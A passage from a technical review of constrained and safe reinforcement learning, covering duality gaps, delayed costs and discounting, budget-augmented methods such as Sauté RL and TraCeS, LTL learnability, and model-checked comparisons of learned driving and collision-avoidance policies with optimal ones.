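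### When the probabilities are uncertain

If the constraint has to hold for the worst of several possible models, the duality gap can be positive. The two-state example by Ma and colleagues shows how this happens.

In state s₀, the agent can stay or try to move to s₁. The attempt fails with probability p, which may lie anywhere in a given range. From s₁, the agent always returns to s₀. The reward is 1 for each step in s₀ and 0 in s₁. For example, suppose p lies between 0 and 0.5, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the constraint requires at least 1.55 discounted steps in s₁.

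The reward is lowest when every attempt succeeds, because the agent then spends the most time away from s₀. The time in s₁ is lowest when half the attempts fail, so the designer has to judge the reward and the constraint under different models.

| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case time in s₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Never try to move | 10 | 0 |
| Try with probability 41% | 7.31 | 1.55 |
| Always try | 5.26 | 3.10 |

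The best feasible policy tries 41% of the time, but the dual value is 7.63, halfway between the rewards of the two extreme policies, which leaves a duality gap of about 0.32. At the best multiplier, λ*, only the extreme policies maximise the Lagrangian. One breaks the requirement, and the other meets it twice over but gives up about 2 units of reward. So no solution of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at λ* here, although one always does when the probabilities are known, even if unsafe policies tie with it.

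In this example, the gap closes if the agent tosses a coin at the start to choose one of the extreme policies and then keeps to it. Averaged over the toss, its worst-case reward is 7.63 and it spends exactly the required time in s₁. This fits a remark by Ma and colleagues that an earlier proof of zero gap used a different set of policies. But in half the runs the agent never visits s₁, a weakness mixture policies also have elsewhere.

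Ma and colleagues instead propose an algorithm without multipliers. They prove that, under regularity conditions, it reaches an approximately optimal policy that meets the constraints to within a tolerance, even in the worst case. They also point out that some primal-dual methods may still converge when the duality gap is positive, although a proof of convergence can no longer rely on the duality theorem.

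## What changes when the cost arrives late?

Discounting gives a late cost little weight, so an optimal or nearly optimal policy can have a high chance of failing late unless the designer raises the penalty to compensate. A cost can be late in several ways. Harm can occur long after it becomes unavoidable, as when a cracked gear breaks weeks later. Many steps can each use part of a budget before it is exceeded. Or someone may accept or reject a run only after it ends. Requirements such as "never fail" have no deadline, and no finite amount of experience guarantees a nearly optimal policy for them.

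### Harm that becomes unavoidable early

The formula for the penalty threshold p* divides by γ^(T_f), where T_f is the longest time a doomed agent can put off failure. The threshold therefore grows roughly as γ^(−T_f). With γ = 0.99, this factor is about 2.7 for a delay of 100 steps, 152 for 500 steps and 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

Suppose the robot that sorts parcels now has γ = 0.99 and earns 1 per step at normal speed, for a discounted total of 100. At double speed it earns 2 per step, but the first fast step cracks a gear, which breaks T steps later whatever the robot does next. Running fast is worth 200 × (1 − γᵀ) − pγᵀ, where p is the penalty for the break. Normal speed is the better choice only if p exceeds 100 × (γ^(−T) − 2).

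| Steps until the gear breaks | Lowest sufficient penalty | Discounted risk of always running fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 61% |
| 100 | 73 | 37% |
| 500 | 15,000 | 0.66% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 million | 0.004% |

If the gear breaks after 50 steps, the designer needs no penalty, because the robot loses more reward by breaking than it gains by hurrying. If it breaks after 1,000 steps, the penalty has to be more than a million times the reward for a step. (The general formula for p* gives figures only 2 units higher.)

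Massiani and colleagues find the same exponential growth in their example of a robot on a shelf, where the formula is exact. If the fall takes five times as long, the threshold rises from about 4.4 to about 295.

One proposal is to penalise the earliest sign that failure is unavoidable. If a sensor can detect the cracked gear one step after the robot speeds up, a penalty of just over 101 at that moment is enough, however long the gear lasts. This requires the designer to know which early events make failure certain.

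A longer time horizon also helps. With γ = 0.999, the threshold for a delay of 1,000 steps falls from 2.3 million to about 720. But known bounds on training error contain factors of 1/(1 − γ), which rises from 100 to 1,000. A longer horizon can also make failure more attractive if safe states have negative rewards, since failing ends those rewards. The shelf robot's threshold is lowest, at about 4.2, when the time scale of discounting is around 1.5 times the fall time, and it rises towards 6 as the time scale grows.

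When a penalty is extreme, like the 2.3 million here, small relative errors in the critic can be larger than the whole value of working safely. A critic that learns from one-step targets also has to pass the penalty back through about 1,000 states before it affects the choice of speed, and each step can add error.

### What a small discounted risk allows

As the table's last column shows, a robot that is certain to break at step 1,000 has a discounted risk of only 0.004%.

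Any failure by step H adds at least γᴴ to the discounted risk ρ for each unit of probability. It follows that

P(failure by step H) ≤ ρ × γ^(−H).

With a discounted risk of ρ = 0.001 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the chance of failure by step 100 is at most 0.27%, but by step 500 it can be as high as 15%. From step 688 onwards the bound exceeds 100%, so a policy that is certain to fail can still have a discounted risk of 0.001.

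These are worst cases, in which every failure happens at the last moment. If the chance of failure is the same at every step, a discounted risk of 0.001 means only about a 0.5% chance of failure by step 500. But optimisation can push a policy towards the worst case, because if two fatal actions bring the same reward, the one that takes longer to cause failure uses up less of the risk limit.

The same conversion applies to a nearly optimal policy, whose discounted risk is at most ε/(p − p*). Suppose the gear breaks after 1,000 steps and the designer sets p to about 4.6 million, twice the threshold. The chance of failure by step 1,000 is then at most about 0.01ε, or 1% if ε = 1. In this bound, the larger penalty makes up for the delay as long as ε doesn't grow with the penalty. If ε is even 0.01% of the penalty, or about 460, the bound exceeds 100%.

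### A budget that runs out gradually

Suppose a robot may take at most 0.6 units of damage per run, and rough patches in its corridor do varying amounts. Halfway along, it should continue if it can take 0.5 more units and stop if it can take only 0.05 more. A policy based only on the robot's position has to treat these two situations alike.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) solves this by adding the remaining budget z to the state. The value of z starts at the full budget d and falls by the cost of each step. If the costs are discounted, the method also divides z by the discount factor at each step. Because costs are never negative, a budget that has fallen below zero stays there. The limit on the whole run therefore becomes a condition on each state, z ≥ 0.

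The problem is to minimise a task cost instead of maximising reward, and that cost is infinite whenever z is negative. If an optimal policy has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget with probability one, because any positive probability of overspending would make the expected cost infinite. No other policy that stays within the budget with probability one performs better.

The argument doesn't depend on optimality. Any policy with a finite expected cost stays within the budget with probability one, even if it does the task badly. But at least one policy must be certain to stay within the budget. Otherwise, every policy has infinite expected cost, and the objective can't be used to rank them.

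A neural network can't learn infinite values, so the trained version assigns a finite cost n to each step after the budget runs out. Sootla and colleagues prove that ordinary critic-based methods apply to this version and that its optimal policy depends only on the state and the remaining budget. As n grows, the optimal values converge to those of the infinite-cost problem. This convergence doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy is safe at any particular n, and Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings even a large n may give a poor approximation.

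A simple bound shows how large n may need to be. Let V_safe be the lowest expected task cost of any policy that never overspends. Since task costs are never negative, a policy within ε of the optimum incurs the charge by step H with probability at most

(V_safe + ε) / (nγᴴ).

With γ = 0.99, 200 steps per run and a task cost of at most 1 per step, V_safe can be up to about 87. That makes the bound useless at n = 200, but at n = 100,000 it is about 0.65% for an exactly optimal policy.

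### How well does Sauté RL work?

Sootla and colleagues applied the method to several standard algorithms, trained each version five times and usually tested each trained policy on 100 runs. In one task, a pendulum had to swing upright while spending little time near an unsafe angle. Modified versions of PPO, TRPO and soft actor-critic kept that time within the budget in every test run, while CPO and Lagrangian versions of the same three algorithms sometimes exceeded it. The researchers describe this as safety with probability one, but 100 runs without a violation are consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 3% for each policy.

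On a harder task with a double pendulum, Lagrangian TRPO and CPO met the limit on average but used a lot of the budget from some starting positions and little from others. The modified TRPO didn't show this variation. Without the remaining budget in its state, it became too cautious, left part of the budget unused and did worse at the task.

The researchers also varied n on the double pendulum, where the budget was 40.

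| Charge n | Average task score (higher is better) | Safety cost at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 71.7 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 79.3 | 39.7 |
| 1,000 | 84.0 | 39.4 |
| 10,000 | 79.0 | 39.5 |
| 100,000 | 76.4 | 39.5 |

At least 95% of runs stayed within the budget at every setting. Even n = 0 worked fairly well, probably because the agent then earned nothing after overspending. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs, but there were more such runs at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since the task costs lie between 0 and 1. The bound above becomes useful only at values of n where training got worse.

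In a navigation task with a simulated car and a budget of 20, the method's average safety cost during training was 0.22, and at least 99% of runs had a cost of zero. The remaining runs, at most 1% of the total, must therefore have averaged about 22 or more, which is over the budget. With Lagrangian TRPO, the worst tenth of runs had costs of 51 or more. The method made violations much rarer in this task but did not eliminate them.

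*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) later tested the TRPO version on four other tasks with a cost limit of 25. The average cost was between 13.8 and 22.4 on three of them, but 41.3 on the fourth, in which a rolling ball has to move fast. Some runs on that task must have exceeded the limit, so the trained policies can fall well short of the theorem's guarantee.

Because the budget is part of the state, an operator can change it after training. Policies that Sootla and colleagues trained with a budget of 60 sometimes exceeded the new budget when tested at 40 and 80. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 gave better results.

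### Cancelling the discount

The penalty in Sauté RL still counts for less the later it comes, because the task's discount factor applies to it. If a robot uses so much energy early on that it's bound to exceed its energy budget 500 steps later, a discount factor of 0.99 makes the penalty 152 times smaller.

In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) add the accumulated cost to the state and subtract a penalty from the reward once that cost passes the limit c_max. They divide the penalty at step t by γᵗ, which cancels the discounting. A run whose total cost D exceeds the limit therefore loses exactly λD from its discounted score, whether it passes the limit early or late.

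The late penalties are still hard to learn. With γ = 0.99, a penalty at step 1,000 is 23,000 times as large as it would be at the start, and the critic has to represent both. The agent also needs the time as an input, because the penalty depends on it, but the augmented state, as defined, contains only the original state and the accumulated cost.

Their thresholds cover several kinds of constraint. Let J_free be the best value when the agent ignores the limit, and J_never the best value of any policy that never exceeds it. Every optimal policy then exceeds the limit with probability at most α if

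λ ≥ (J_free − J_never) / (α × c_max).

An optimal policy must score at least J_never, and its reward before penalties can't exceed J_free. Its expected penalty is therefore at most J_free − J_never, and each violating run incurs a penalty of at least λ × c_max.

The same reasoning applies when training leaves a policy ε short of the optimum, with ε added to J_free − J_never. Suppose J_free is 120, J_never is 100, and the limit is 10. To guarantee that at most 1% of runs exceed the limit, λ must be at least 200 for an optimal policy. With λ at 200, a policy that falls short of the optimum by 5 could exceed the limit in up to 1.25% of runs. Raising λ to 250 would restore the 1% guarantee if the error stayed the same.

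For a limit on expected cost, Jiang and colleagues instead divide J_free − J_never by a measure of how far below the limit costs stay in runs that satisfy it. If some policy can incur a cost of exactly c_max in every run, this measure is zero and the theorem requires an infinite λ. An infinite λ rules out any run above the limit, as the infinite cost does in Sauté RL.

They also show that applying a fixed penalty per step, whatever the size of the violation, makes each optimal policy the best one for some limit on the probability of exceeding c_max. The designer can't set that limit directly because it depends on λ in a way that is usually unknown, so reaching a particular limit takes trial and error. In their algorithm, λ starts high and shrinks by 5% whenever the highest cost in recent episodes is within c_max, down to a fixed minimum. λ never rises, so the algorithm can't correct a starting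 value that is too low.

### Labels that arrive at the end of an episode

In many tasks, nobody measures the cost of each step. A person or a monitoring system accepts or rejects a finished run, and the agent observes neither the cost nor the limit behind the decision. When a run of 1,000 steps ends in rejection, the algorithm has to infer which steps caused it.

TraCeS trains a neural network to estimate the probability that a run is still acceptable. The network reads the run step by step, keeps a summary of what has happened so far and gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The estimated probability at any step is the product of the factors up to that step. Because no factor can exceed 1, this probability never rises, which fits the researchers' assumption that later behaviour can't undo a violation. Training adjusts the factors until the products match the labels.

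The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor. If three steps have factors of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.98, the run has an estimated 49% chance of being acceptable. The steps cost 0.01, 0.69 and 0.02, so nearly all of the total comes from the second step. Because these costs add up over a run, a standard constrained algorithm can use them. Low and colleagues use PPO-Lagrangian. To require that a share d of runs be acceptable, they limit the expected total cost to −ln d, which is about 0.105 for d = 0.9.

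This limit is stricter than the requirement. Suppose 95% of a policy's runs are certain to be acceptable and the other 5% each have only a 0.1% chance of being acceptable. The policy meets the 90% requirement, but its expected cost is about 0.35, more than three times the limit. Any policy that satisfies the limit also satisfies the requirement, whether or not it is optimal. However, this holds only for the network's estimates, so an unsafe policy can appear to satisfy the limit if the network underestimates the risk of a dangerous kind of run.

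Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated movement and navigation tasks. They generated labels from a hidden cost with a limit of 25 per run, and the agent saw only the labels. Its average cost was below 25 on all 12 tasks. A simpler network trained on the same kind of labels stayed below the limit on five. PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true costs, stayed below it on seven but earned more reward than TraCeS on 11. TraCeS limits the share of rejected runs, however, and an average cost below 25 doesn't show that 90% of runs were acceptable.

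The experiments also varied how often the labels arrived. One test compared labels every 20, 40 and 100 steps, using 1,000 labelled runs. A separate test had only one label at the end of each run but used 5,000 runs. The table shows the average cost, again with a limit of 25.

| Labels | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 20 steps | 16.3 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 22.6 |
| Every 40 steps | 14.3 | 28.3 | 24.5 | 29.6 |
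| Every 100 steps | 14.0 | 22.6 | 26.3 | 28.0 |
| End of run only | 16.6 | 50.8 | Not tested | Not tested |

The effect of delay depended on the task. The four-legged Ant met the limit even with a single label at the end, but HalfCheetah's average cost rose to twice the limit and varied widely between training runs. Two other tasks had average costs of 26.6 and 6.2 with only final labels. Low and colleagues suggest that failures are easier to identify in some tasks, or that some tasks allow high reward at costs further below the limit.

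Training also has to assign the cost to the step that caused it. In the trained networks, the estimated cost usually peaked around when the true total passed 25. For a budget, earlier steps may have contributed just as much to that total. For the cracked gear, the estimate would peak when the gear breaks, long after the fast step that caused the break, because frequent labels would mark the robot as acceptable until then. A cost critic would still have to trace the cost back to that step, and discounting would cause the same problem as before.

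Human labels are scarcer and less consistent. In one test, a person labelled 100 runs for each training run by whether HalfCheetah stayed upright for 150 steps. With the resulting policies, it stayed upright in 67% of test runs, compared with 50% for an earlier method and 33% for the simpler network, but each figure comes from only 30 runs. When Low and colleagues reversed 5% of the labels at random, the one-legged Hopper's average cost rose from 18.0 to 33.9, well above the limit, although they describe their method as robust to moderate label noise.

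### Requirements without a deadline

Some requirements have no time limit. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. The formula F *goal* means that the agent eventually reaches the goal, and G *safe* means that it is always safe. An optimal policy maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, without discounting.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask when an algorithm can use a finite sample to find a policy that is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ, the LTL formula for the objective and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. They prove that such an algorithm exists for a formula if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. "Safe for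 the next 100 steps" meets this condition, but "always safe" and "eventually reaches the goal" don't.

Their simplest counterexample is a pair of environments, each with three states. The agent starts in g, and its goal is to reach h. The third state, q, is a trap it can never leave. The agent has two actions, and each leaves it in g with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, in one environment, the first action leads to h and the second leads to q. In the other environment, the actions are swapped.

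The best policy always chooses the action that leads to h, and it succeeds with probability one however small p is. But until the agent has left g at least once, the environments look identical. After N attempts, the chance that it has never left is (1 − p)ᴺ. In that case it can only guess, and no policy can be close to optimal in both environments. To succeed with probability 1 − δ in both, the algorithm therefore needs at least

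N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

samples. For 90% confidence, this is 16 samples when p = 0.1, about 1,600 when p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough.

The same pair of environments works for the safety requirement "never reach q". The right action never leads to q and the wrong one eventually does with probability one, yet even a long trial may show no difference. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that no fixed number of steps can decide. For each one, they find a pattern of events that can repeat any number of times without deciding the formula. They then build a similar pair of environments in which the agent repeats that pattern until a rare transition decides the outcome.

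Experiments illustrating the theorem tested 15 combinations of reward design and learning algorithm. The algorithms all stored their estimates in tables. On the three-state example, p ranged from 0.1 to 0.001 and the sample size from 10 to 100,000. The experiments measured how often, over many training runs, the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best. With enough samples, the algorithms usually succeeded, but the number they needed rose sharply as p fell. In a small grid world, the number needed also depended on the transition probabilities. The algorithms can therefore work well in a particular environment, but an operator who doesn't know the probabilities can't tell whether training has lasted long enough. The theorem itself covers any learning algorithm, including one that uses neural networks.

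A designer can avoid the problem by knowing more about the environment. For example, if no possible transition has a probability below 0.001, about 3,000 attempts will reveal a way out of g with 95% probability. Setting a deadline also works in principle, but the general upper bound on the number of samples grows at least with the cube of the deadline, and doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

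Another option is to change the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that a finite sample is enough to learn any uniformly continuous objective. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Discounted reward is uniformly continuous. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, everything after the first 688 steps changes the score by at most 0.1. "Always safe" is not uniformly continuous, because two runs can match for any number of steps before one of them fails.

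A second theorem covers computing time as well as samples, and applies if a program can calculate a run's score to any accuracy. The researchers use their results to show that three existing objectives are learnable. One is the reward machine, which makes rewards depend on the history of a run. Another translates temporal-logic formulas into rewards with discount factors that depend on the history. The third, geometric linear temporal logic, gives each requirement a random deadline. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the results don't require the number of samples to be small.

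With a random deadline, "always safe" becomes "safe until the deadline". If the chance that the deadline hasn't passed by step t is γᵗ, the probability of failing before the deadline is exactly the discounted risk ρ. With γ = 0.99, the deadline comes after about 100 steps on average.

In the three-state example, this change means that mistakes lose little value when p is small. At p = 0.001, an agent that always chooses the wrong action has about a 9% chance of reaching q before the deadline, and at p = 0.000001 the chance is about 0.01%. An algorithm can therefore return the wrong action and still be within ε of the best policy, even though an agent following it without a deadline is certain to reach q.

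## How far do learned policies fall short where the optimum can be computed?

Where researchers can compute the optimum, some trained networks match it to within sampling error, while others fail many times more often than the best possible policy. The reward a network earns in training does not reliably show which group it belongs to.

Small, fully known problems give the most direct evidence because a failure rate alone doesn't show how far a policy is from optimal. A policy that fails in 5% of runs may be the safest one possible in a slippery environment, or an optimal policy might never fail. If the researcher knows every transition probability and the whole problem fits in memory, a probabilistic model checker can calculate the highest or lowest probability of an outcome that any policy can achieve. The researcher can then measure the probability of the same outcome under the learned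 policy and compare the two. Laidlaw and colleagues found that PPO solved 95 of 155 problems exactly, but this finding concerned only reward, so it doesn't show how much safety the other 60 policies lost.

### Two bridges

Paternain and colleagues tested their duality theorems on a grid with two bridges, which makes it possible to separate errors of optimisation from errors of representation. The agent earns 10 for reaching the goal, loses 1 for each step, and must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The safe bridge requires a detour. The policy is a table of action probabilities for each square, not a neural network.

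With the multiplier λ fixed, finding the best policy is a shortest-path problem in which crossing the unsafe bridge adds extra length, and Dijkstra's algorithm solves it exactly. Using this exact step closed the duality gap. Single policy-gradient steps were slower, and in theory they bring the gap only near zero. Both versions ended up on the safe bridge.

Coarser policies fell further short of the optimum because they used one set of action probabilities for each block of neighbouring squares. An agent that has to turn in one square and go straight in the next can't do both reliably if the two squares share a block.

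However, the plots show the duality gap, not how often the agent crossed the unsafe bridge. As in the two-action problem, a policy can be unsafe even when the gap is zero. If the detour adds ten steps and discounting is ignored, both bridges give the same Lagrangian value at λ = 10, so a policy that always crosses the unsafe one has the same value as the best feasible policy.

Exact maximisation does not remove this problem. Dijkstra's algorithm returns a single path, which is the unsafe one whenever λ is below 10. λ rises by 0.99 times the step size after a round on the unsafe path and falls by 0.01 times the step size after a round on the safe path, so in the long run about one round in a hundred produces a policy that always takes the unsafe path. This fits the reported outcome, since the other 99 rounds produce the safe path. But a designer who stopped training at one of the unsafe rounds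 would deploy an unsafe policy with a duality gap close to zero.

### A collision-avoidance table and its neural copy

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, directly measured the safety of a system that tells a pilot to climb, descend or do nothing when another aircraft approaches. The system is loosely modelled on ACAS X, a family of real collision-avoidance systems. Dynamic programming on a known model of the two aircraft produces a large table of the value of each advisory in each situation. Small neural networks then learn to reproduce the table, because in earlier work such networks needed about a thousandth of the table's storage.

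The networks learned by copying correct answers, not by reinforcement learning, so they didn't have to explore or learn from their own estimates. The study therefore tests how much safety a network loses when it approximates a good policy, but it leaves out several of the errors that deep reinforcement learning adds.

The failure is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues compared three figures for its probability: a model checker's estimate for the table, an estimate for the networks from 1,000 simulations, and a proved upper bound for the networks. To get the bound, they divided the situations into small cells and used a verification tool to find every advisory a network could give within each cell. They then assumed the worst of those advisories and the worst possible next cell.

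The table shows the bounds for encounters that start 40 seconds before the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally.

| Starting situation | Proved upper bound on near-collision probability |
|---|---|
| Both aircraft level | 4.73% |
| Own aircraft climbing at 60 feet per second, the other level | 4.62% |
| Both climbing at 60 feet per second | 4.37% |
| Any situation in the model | 6.05% |

The paper plots the other two estimates without listing their values. For level flight, both follow the bound closely and never exceed it, so at 40 seconds they are at most 4.73%. The networks' bound is slightly higher than the estimate for the table, but it includes slack from the method, so the networks may be no less safe. In a simplified version where the other aircraft always descends at 90 feet per second, the bound for the same networks fell from 100% with about 340,000 cells to 37.2% with 2.3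 million and 2.68% with 12 million. Any real loss of safety from copying the table appears to be small, but the experiment doesn't show exactly how small.

These figures also depend on the model and the objective. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time after an advisory to climb or descend. The table is optimal for a reward that penalises unnecessary alerts as well as near-collisions, so it may not be the safest policy.

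### Racetrack

The closest comparisons for networks trained by reinforcement learning come from Racetrack, a driving game on a grid. A car has a position and a velocity, and at each step the driver picks one of nine accelerations. With a fixed probability, the road is slippery and the acceleration has no effect. The car must reach the goal line without hitting a wall.

*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to test such drivers. A program simulates the game, uses the network to choose each action, and counts how many runs succeed or crash. An exact model checker can compute the best achievable probability from the same description of the game. The extended version, *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022), has the fullest results, with estimates accurate to within one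 percentage point with 95% confidence.

The drivers were small networks trained by deep Q-learning. Each network estimated the future reward for each action and took the action with the highest estimate. Accelerations failed 20% of the time. For each of three maps, the researchers took the network with the highest training return and started it, at rest, from every square. On the smallest map, the probability of a crash was below 10% from most squares. On the other two, it was above 50% from significant parts of the track.

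Those results weren't compared with an optimum, so some of the crashes may have been unavoidable. The researchers computed the optimum for one of the larger maps in a stress test where accelerations failed half the time. The network matched the best possible chance of reaching the goal only near the goal line, and did much worse elsewhere. Even the optimal policy wasn't certain to finish. The network had trained on a less slippery road, so its shortfall reflects the change in conditions as well as imperfect training.

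Researchers using the same method have also published exact figures for a version of Racetrack and for a problem in which a car has to cross a city with traffic lights without an accident.

| Problem | Best trained network reaches the goal | Optimal policy reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| City driving | 86.57% | 86.45% |
| Racetrack | 97.30% | 99.99% |

The city network appears to beat the optimum only because its figure is an estimate from simulations, accurate to about one percentage point. For practical purposes, it is as good as optimal. On Racetrack, the network's success rate is less than three percentage points below the optimum, but it fails in about 2.7% of runs, about 270 times as often as the optimal policy, which fails in 0.01%. Deep Q-learning failed altogether on two other problems, one about elevators and the other about a communication protocol.

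### High return, low safety

The table makes deep Q-learning look better than it is, because it shows only the best of many networks saved every 1,000 training episodes. On Racetrack, some of the other saved networks reached the goal only about 20% of the time, although the training return had become fairly stable. An engineer who looked only at the return could easily have picked one of these networks.

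Gros and colleagues found a similar problem on one of their larger maps. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, the return and the overall chance of reaching the goal both rose slightly, but in an area near the start of the track, that chance fell below 25%. Training episodes began all over the map, so a gain in one region could hide a loss in another. On a ring-shaped map, networks that trained only from the starting line happened to find the lower route first and never learned to drive on the upper part.

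The training objective explains part of the gap between the learned policies and the safest policy. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 100, a crash gave a penalty of between 20 and 50, and the discount factor was 0.99. Suppose a driver can finish one step sooner by taking a risk x of crashing at the end, and the crash penalty is 50. The shortcut has the higher expected return if 100(1 − x) − 50x exceeds 99, which holds for any x below about 0.67%. A perfectly trained network would therefore take a risk of that size for every step it could save, whereas a policy that maximises the chance of reaching the goal would never add risk to save time.

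A larger penalty for crashing would shrink this part of the gap, and in theory it would do no harm on a track that a careful driver can nearly always finish. In practice, networks trained with larger penalties learned to stand still or drive in circles, and those trained with smaller ones tended to crash quickly. The researchers chose the rewards that made training work rather than those that best described the task.

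### Copying an optimal driver

A policy can choose nearly optimal actions and still be unsafe. In *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Gros, Höller and colleagues (2020) gave several learners the same driving task. Some learned to imitate optimal actions computed by the A* search algorithm for a road that is never slippery. Another learned by deep Q-learning, without examples.

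From the starting line on a dry road, every learner reached the goal every time. The Q-learning driver succeeded most often in the harder tests, which used random starting points or a slippery road where 10% of accelerations failed. From the starting line on the slippery road, it reached the goal more than 1.5 times as often as the best imitator, even though that imitator had received extra expert advice about the situations it encountered.

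Networks that had copied the expert's examples chose the optimal action more often than the Q-learning driver did, but they also crashed more. The researchers explain that the fastest routes pass very close to walls, so they are safe only for a driver that never makes a mistake. A slight deviation is fatal, much as it is for Hao's robot arm when it skims the surface of a pillar. The Q-learning driver took longer routes and earned less reward than the A* policy. It chose fatal actions fairly often when placed in random situations, so the researchers infer that in ordinary driving it avoids the places where it would make such mistakes.

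Some of the imitators' crashes happened simply because a plan for a dry road isn't optimal on a slippery one. But the ranking was the same in the tests without slips, where the expert's actions were optimal.

A theorem that the optimal policy is safe may not hold for a learned policy that agrees with it in 99% of states, since safety depends on which states make up the other 1%. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives an extreme example from Frozen Lake, a game about crossing ice with holes in it. A network that agrees with the expert in every state except one can still do badly if its action in that state leads into a hole. The paper recommends simulating complete runs and comparing their average rewards instead of counting matching actions.

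### What larger problems leave unknown

Exact comparisons become impossible long before problems reach a realistic size. They require a model that gives every transition probability, and the model checker must explore every state to compute the optimum. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that even the simulation half of the Racetrack method requires a formal, executable model of the problem. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, in *PyDSMC*, consider this requirement impractical for most AI benchmarks and observe that researchers often judge trained agents by their training curves alone.

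One small problem is enough to refute a general claim, and Racetrack shows that a stable, high return does not guarantee nearly optimal safety. But the shortfall on small problems can't be used to predict the shortfall elsewhere. Bigger problems usually have longer runs, with more chances for a fatal error, and more situations that training rarely covers, which could widen the shortfall. They also usually come with more data, better algorithms and larger networks than the Racetrack drivers' two hidden layers of 64 units, which could narrow it.

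The 2022 Racetrack study scaled up one map until the problem had almost 150 million states. The time needed to test a network from one starting square grew only in proportion to the size of the map, so simulation remains practical. But the researchers deliberately compared networks with similar training returns, to measure how long testing takes. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether learned policies fall further short of the optimum as the problem grows.

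Simulation alone can't measure how far a policy falls short of the optimum. In *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)*, D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) try to approximate the best trade-offs between several objectives by simulating policies picked at random rather than trained. Where a problem is small enough, they check the result against exact trade-offs from a model checker called Storm. On larger problems, they can guarantee with a chosen level of confidence that certain results are achievable, but they can't set an upper limit on what is achievable, because the sample may have missed a better policy.

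The search is likely to miss a safer policy that does the task equally well. The search method identifies each policy by a 32-bit number, which allows for about 4.3 billion policies, but a problem with nine actions and only 11 states has 31 billion deterministic ones. In a large problem, a designer who happens to sample such a safer policy learns that the trained network falls short of the optimum, but if the search finds nothing better, the network may be optimal or far from it.

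## Do deep reinforcement learning algorithms meet their constraints on benchmarks?

Some algorithms meet their constraints on average. On the standard benchmarks, Lagrangian methods often bring a policy's average cost close to the limit, though they give up a lot of reward and violate the limit many times during training. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which has a theoretical bound on the violation after every update, exceeded the limit by a wide margin. Since nobody knows the optimal policies for these tasks, researchers can only check whether a policy meets its limit and compare its reward with that of other methods.

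### What Safety Gym measures

The robot in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a point that can turn and drive, a small car, or a four-legged walker called Doggo. It has to reach a series of goals, press buttons or push a box, while avoiding hazard zones on the floor, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects. Three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter give 18 environments with constraints. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot can't memorise a route.

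Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and a step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), which introduced the suite, sets the limit on expected total cost at 25, so a policy can meet the limit while behaving unsafely in 2.5% of its steps on average.

The paper recommends measuring the final policy's average return, its average cost, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. A cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode just met the limit. The paper ranks any policy that breaks the limit below every policy that meets it.

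Ji and colleagues released Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, in 2023. It has similar navigation tasks, plus velocity tasks in which robots such as Ant and Half-Cheetah earn reward for running fast but must stay within a speed limit. Many researchers still use a cost limit of 25, as Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey do in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

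### CPO's update and its bound

Most of the guarantees so far apply to the solution of a whole problem. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) instead bounds the cost of each policy that training produces. The bound holds for any class of policies, including neural networks, even when the policy is far from optimal.

The difficulty is to predict the cost of a new policy from data that the old one collected. CPO uses the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is how much more future cost action a brings in state s than the old policy would incur on average. The predicted cost of a new policy is

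C(old policy) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ),

where the states come from the old policy and the actions from the new one. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is at most d. It searches only a "trust region" of policies that differ little from the old one. The difference is the average KL divergence between their action probabilities, and it may not exceed a small number δ.

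The prediction is slightly wrong because the new policy will visit different states. Achiam and colleagues bound the error by the difference between the two policies, much as Paternain and colleagues' lemma does for occupancy measures. If CPO solves the update exactly, the new policy's true cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γε_C/(1 − γ)².

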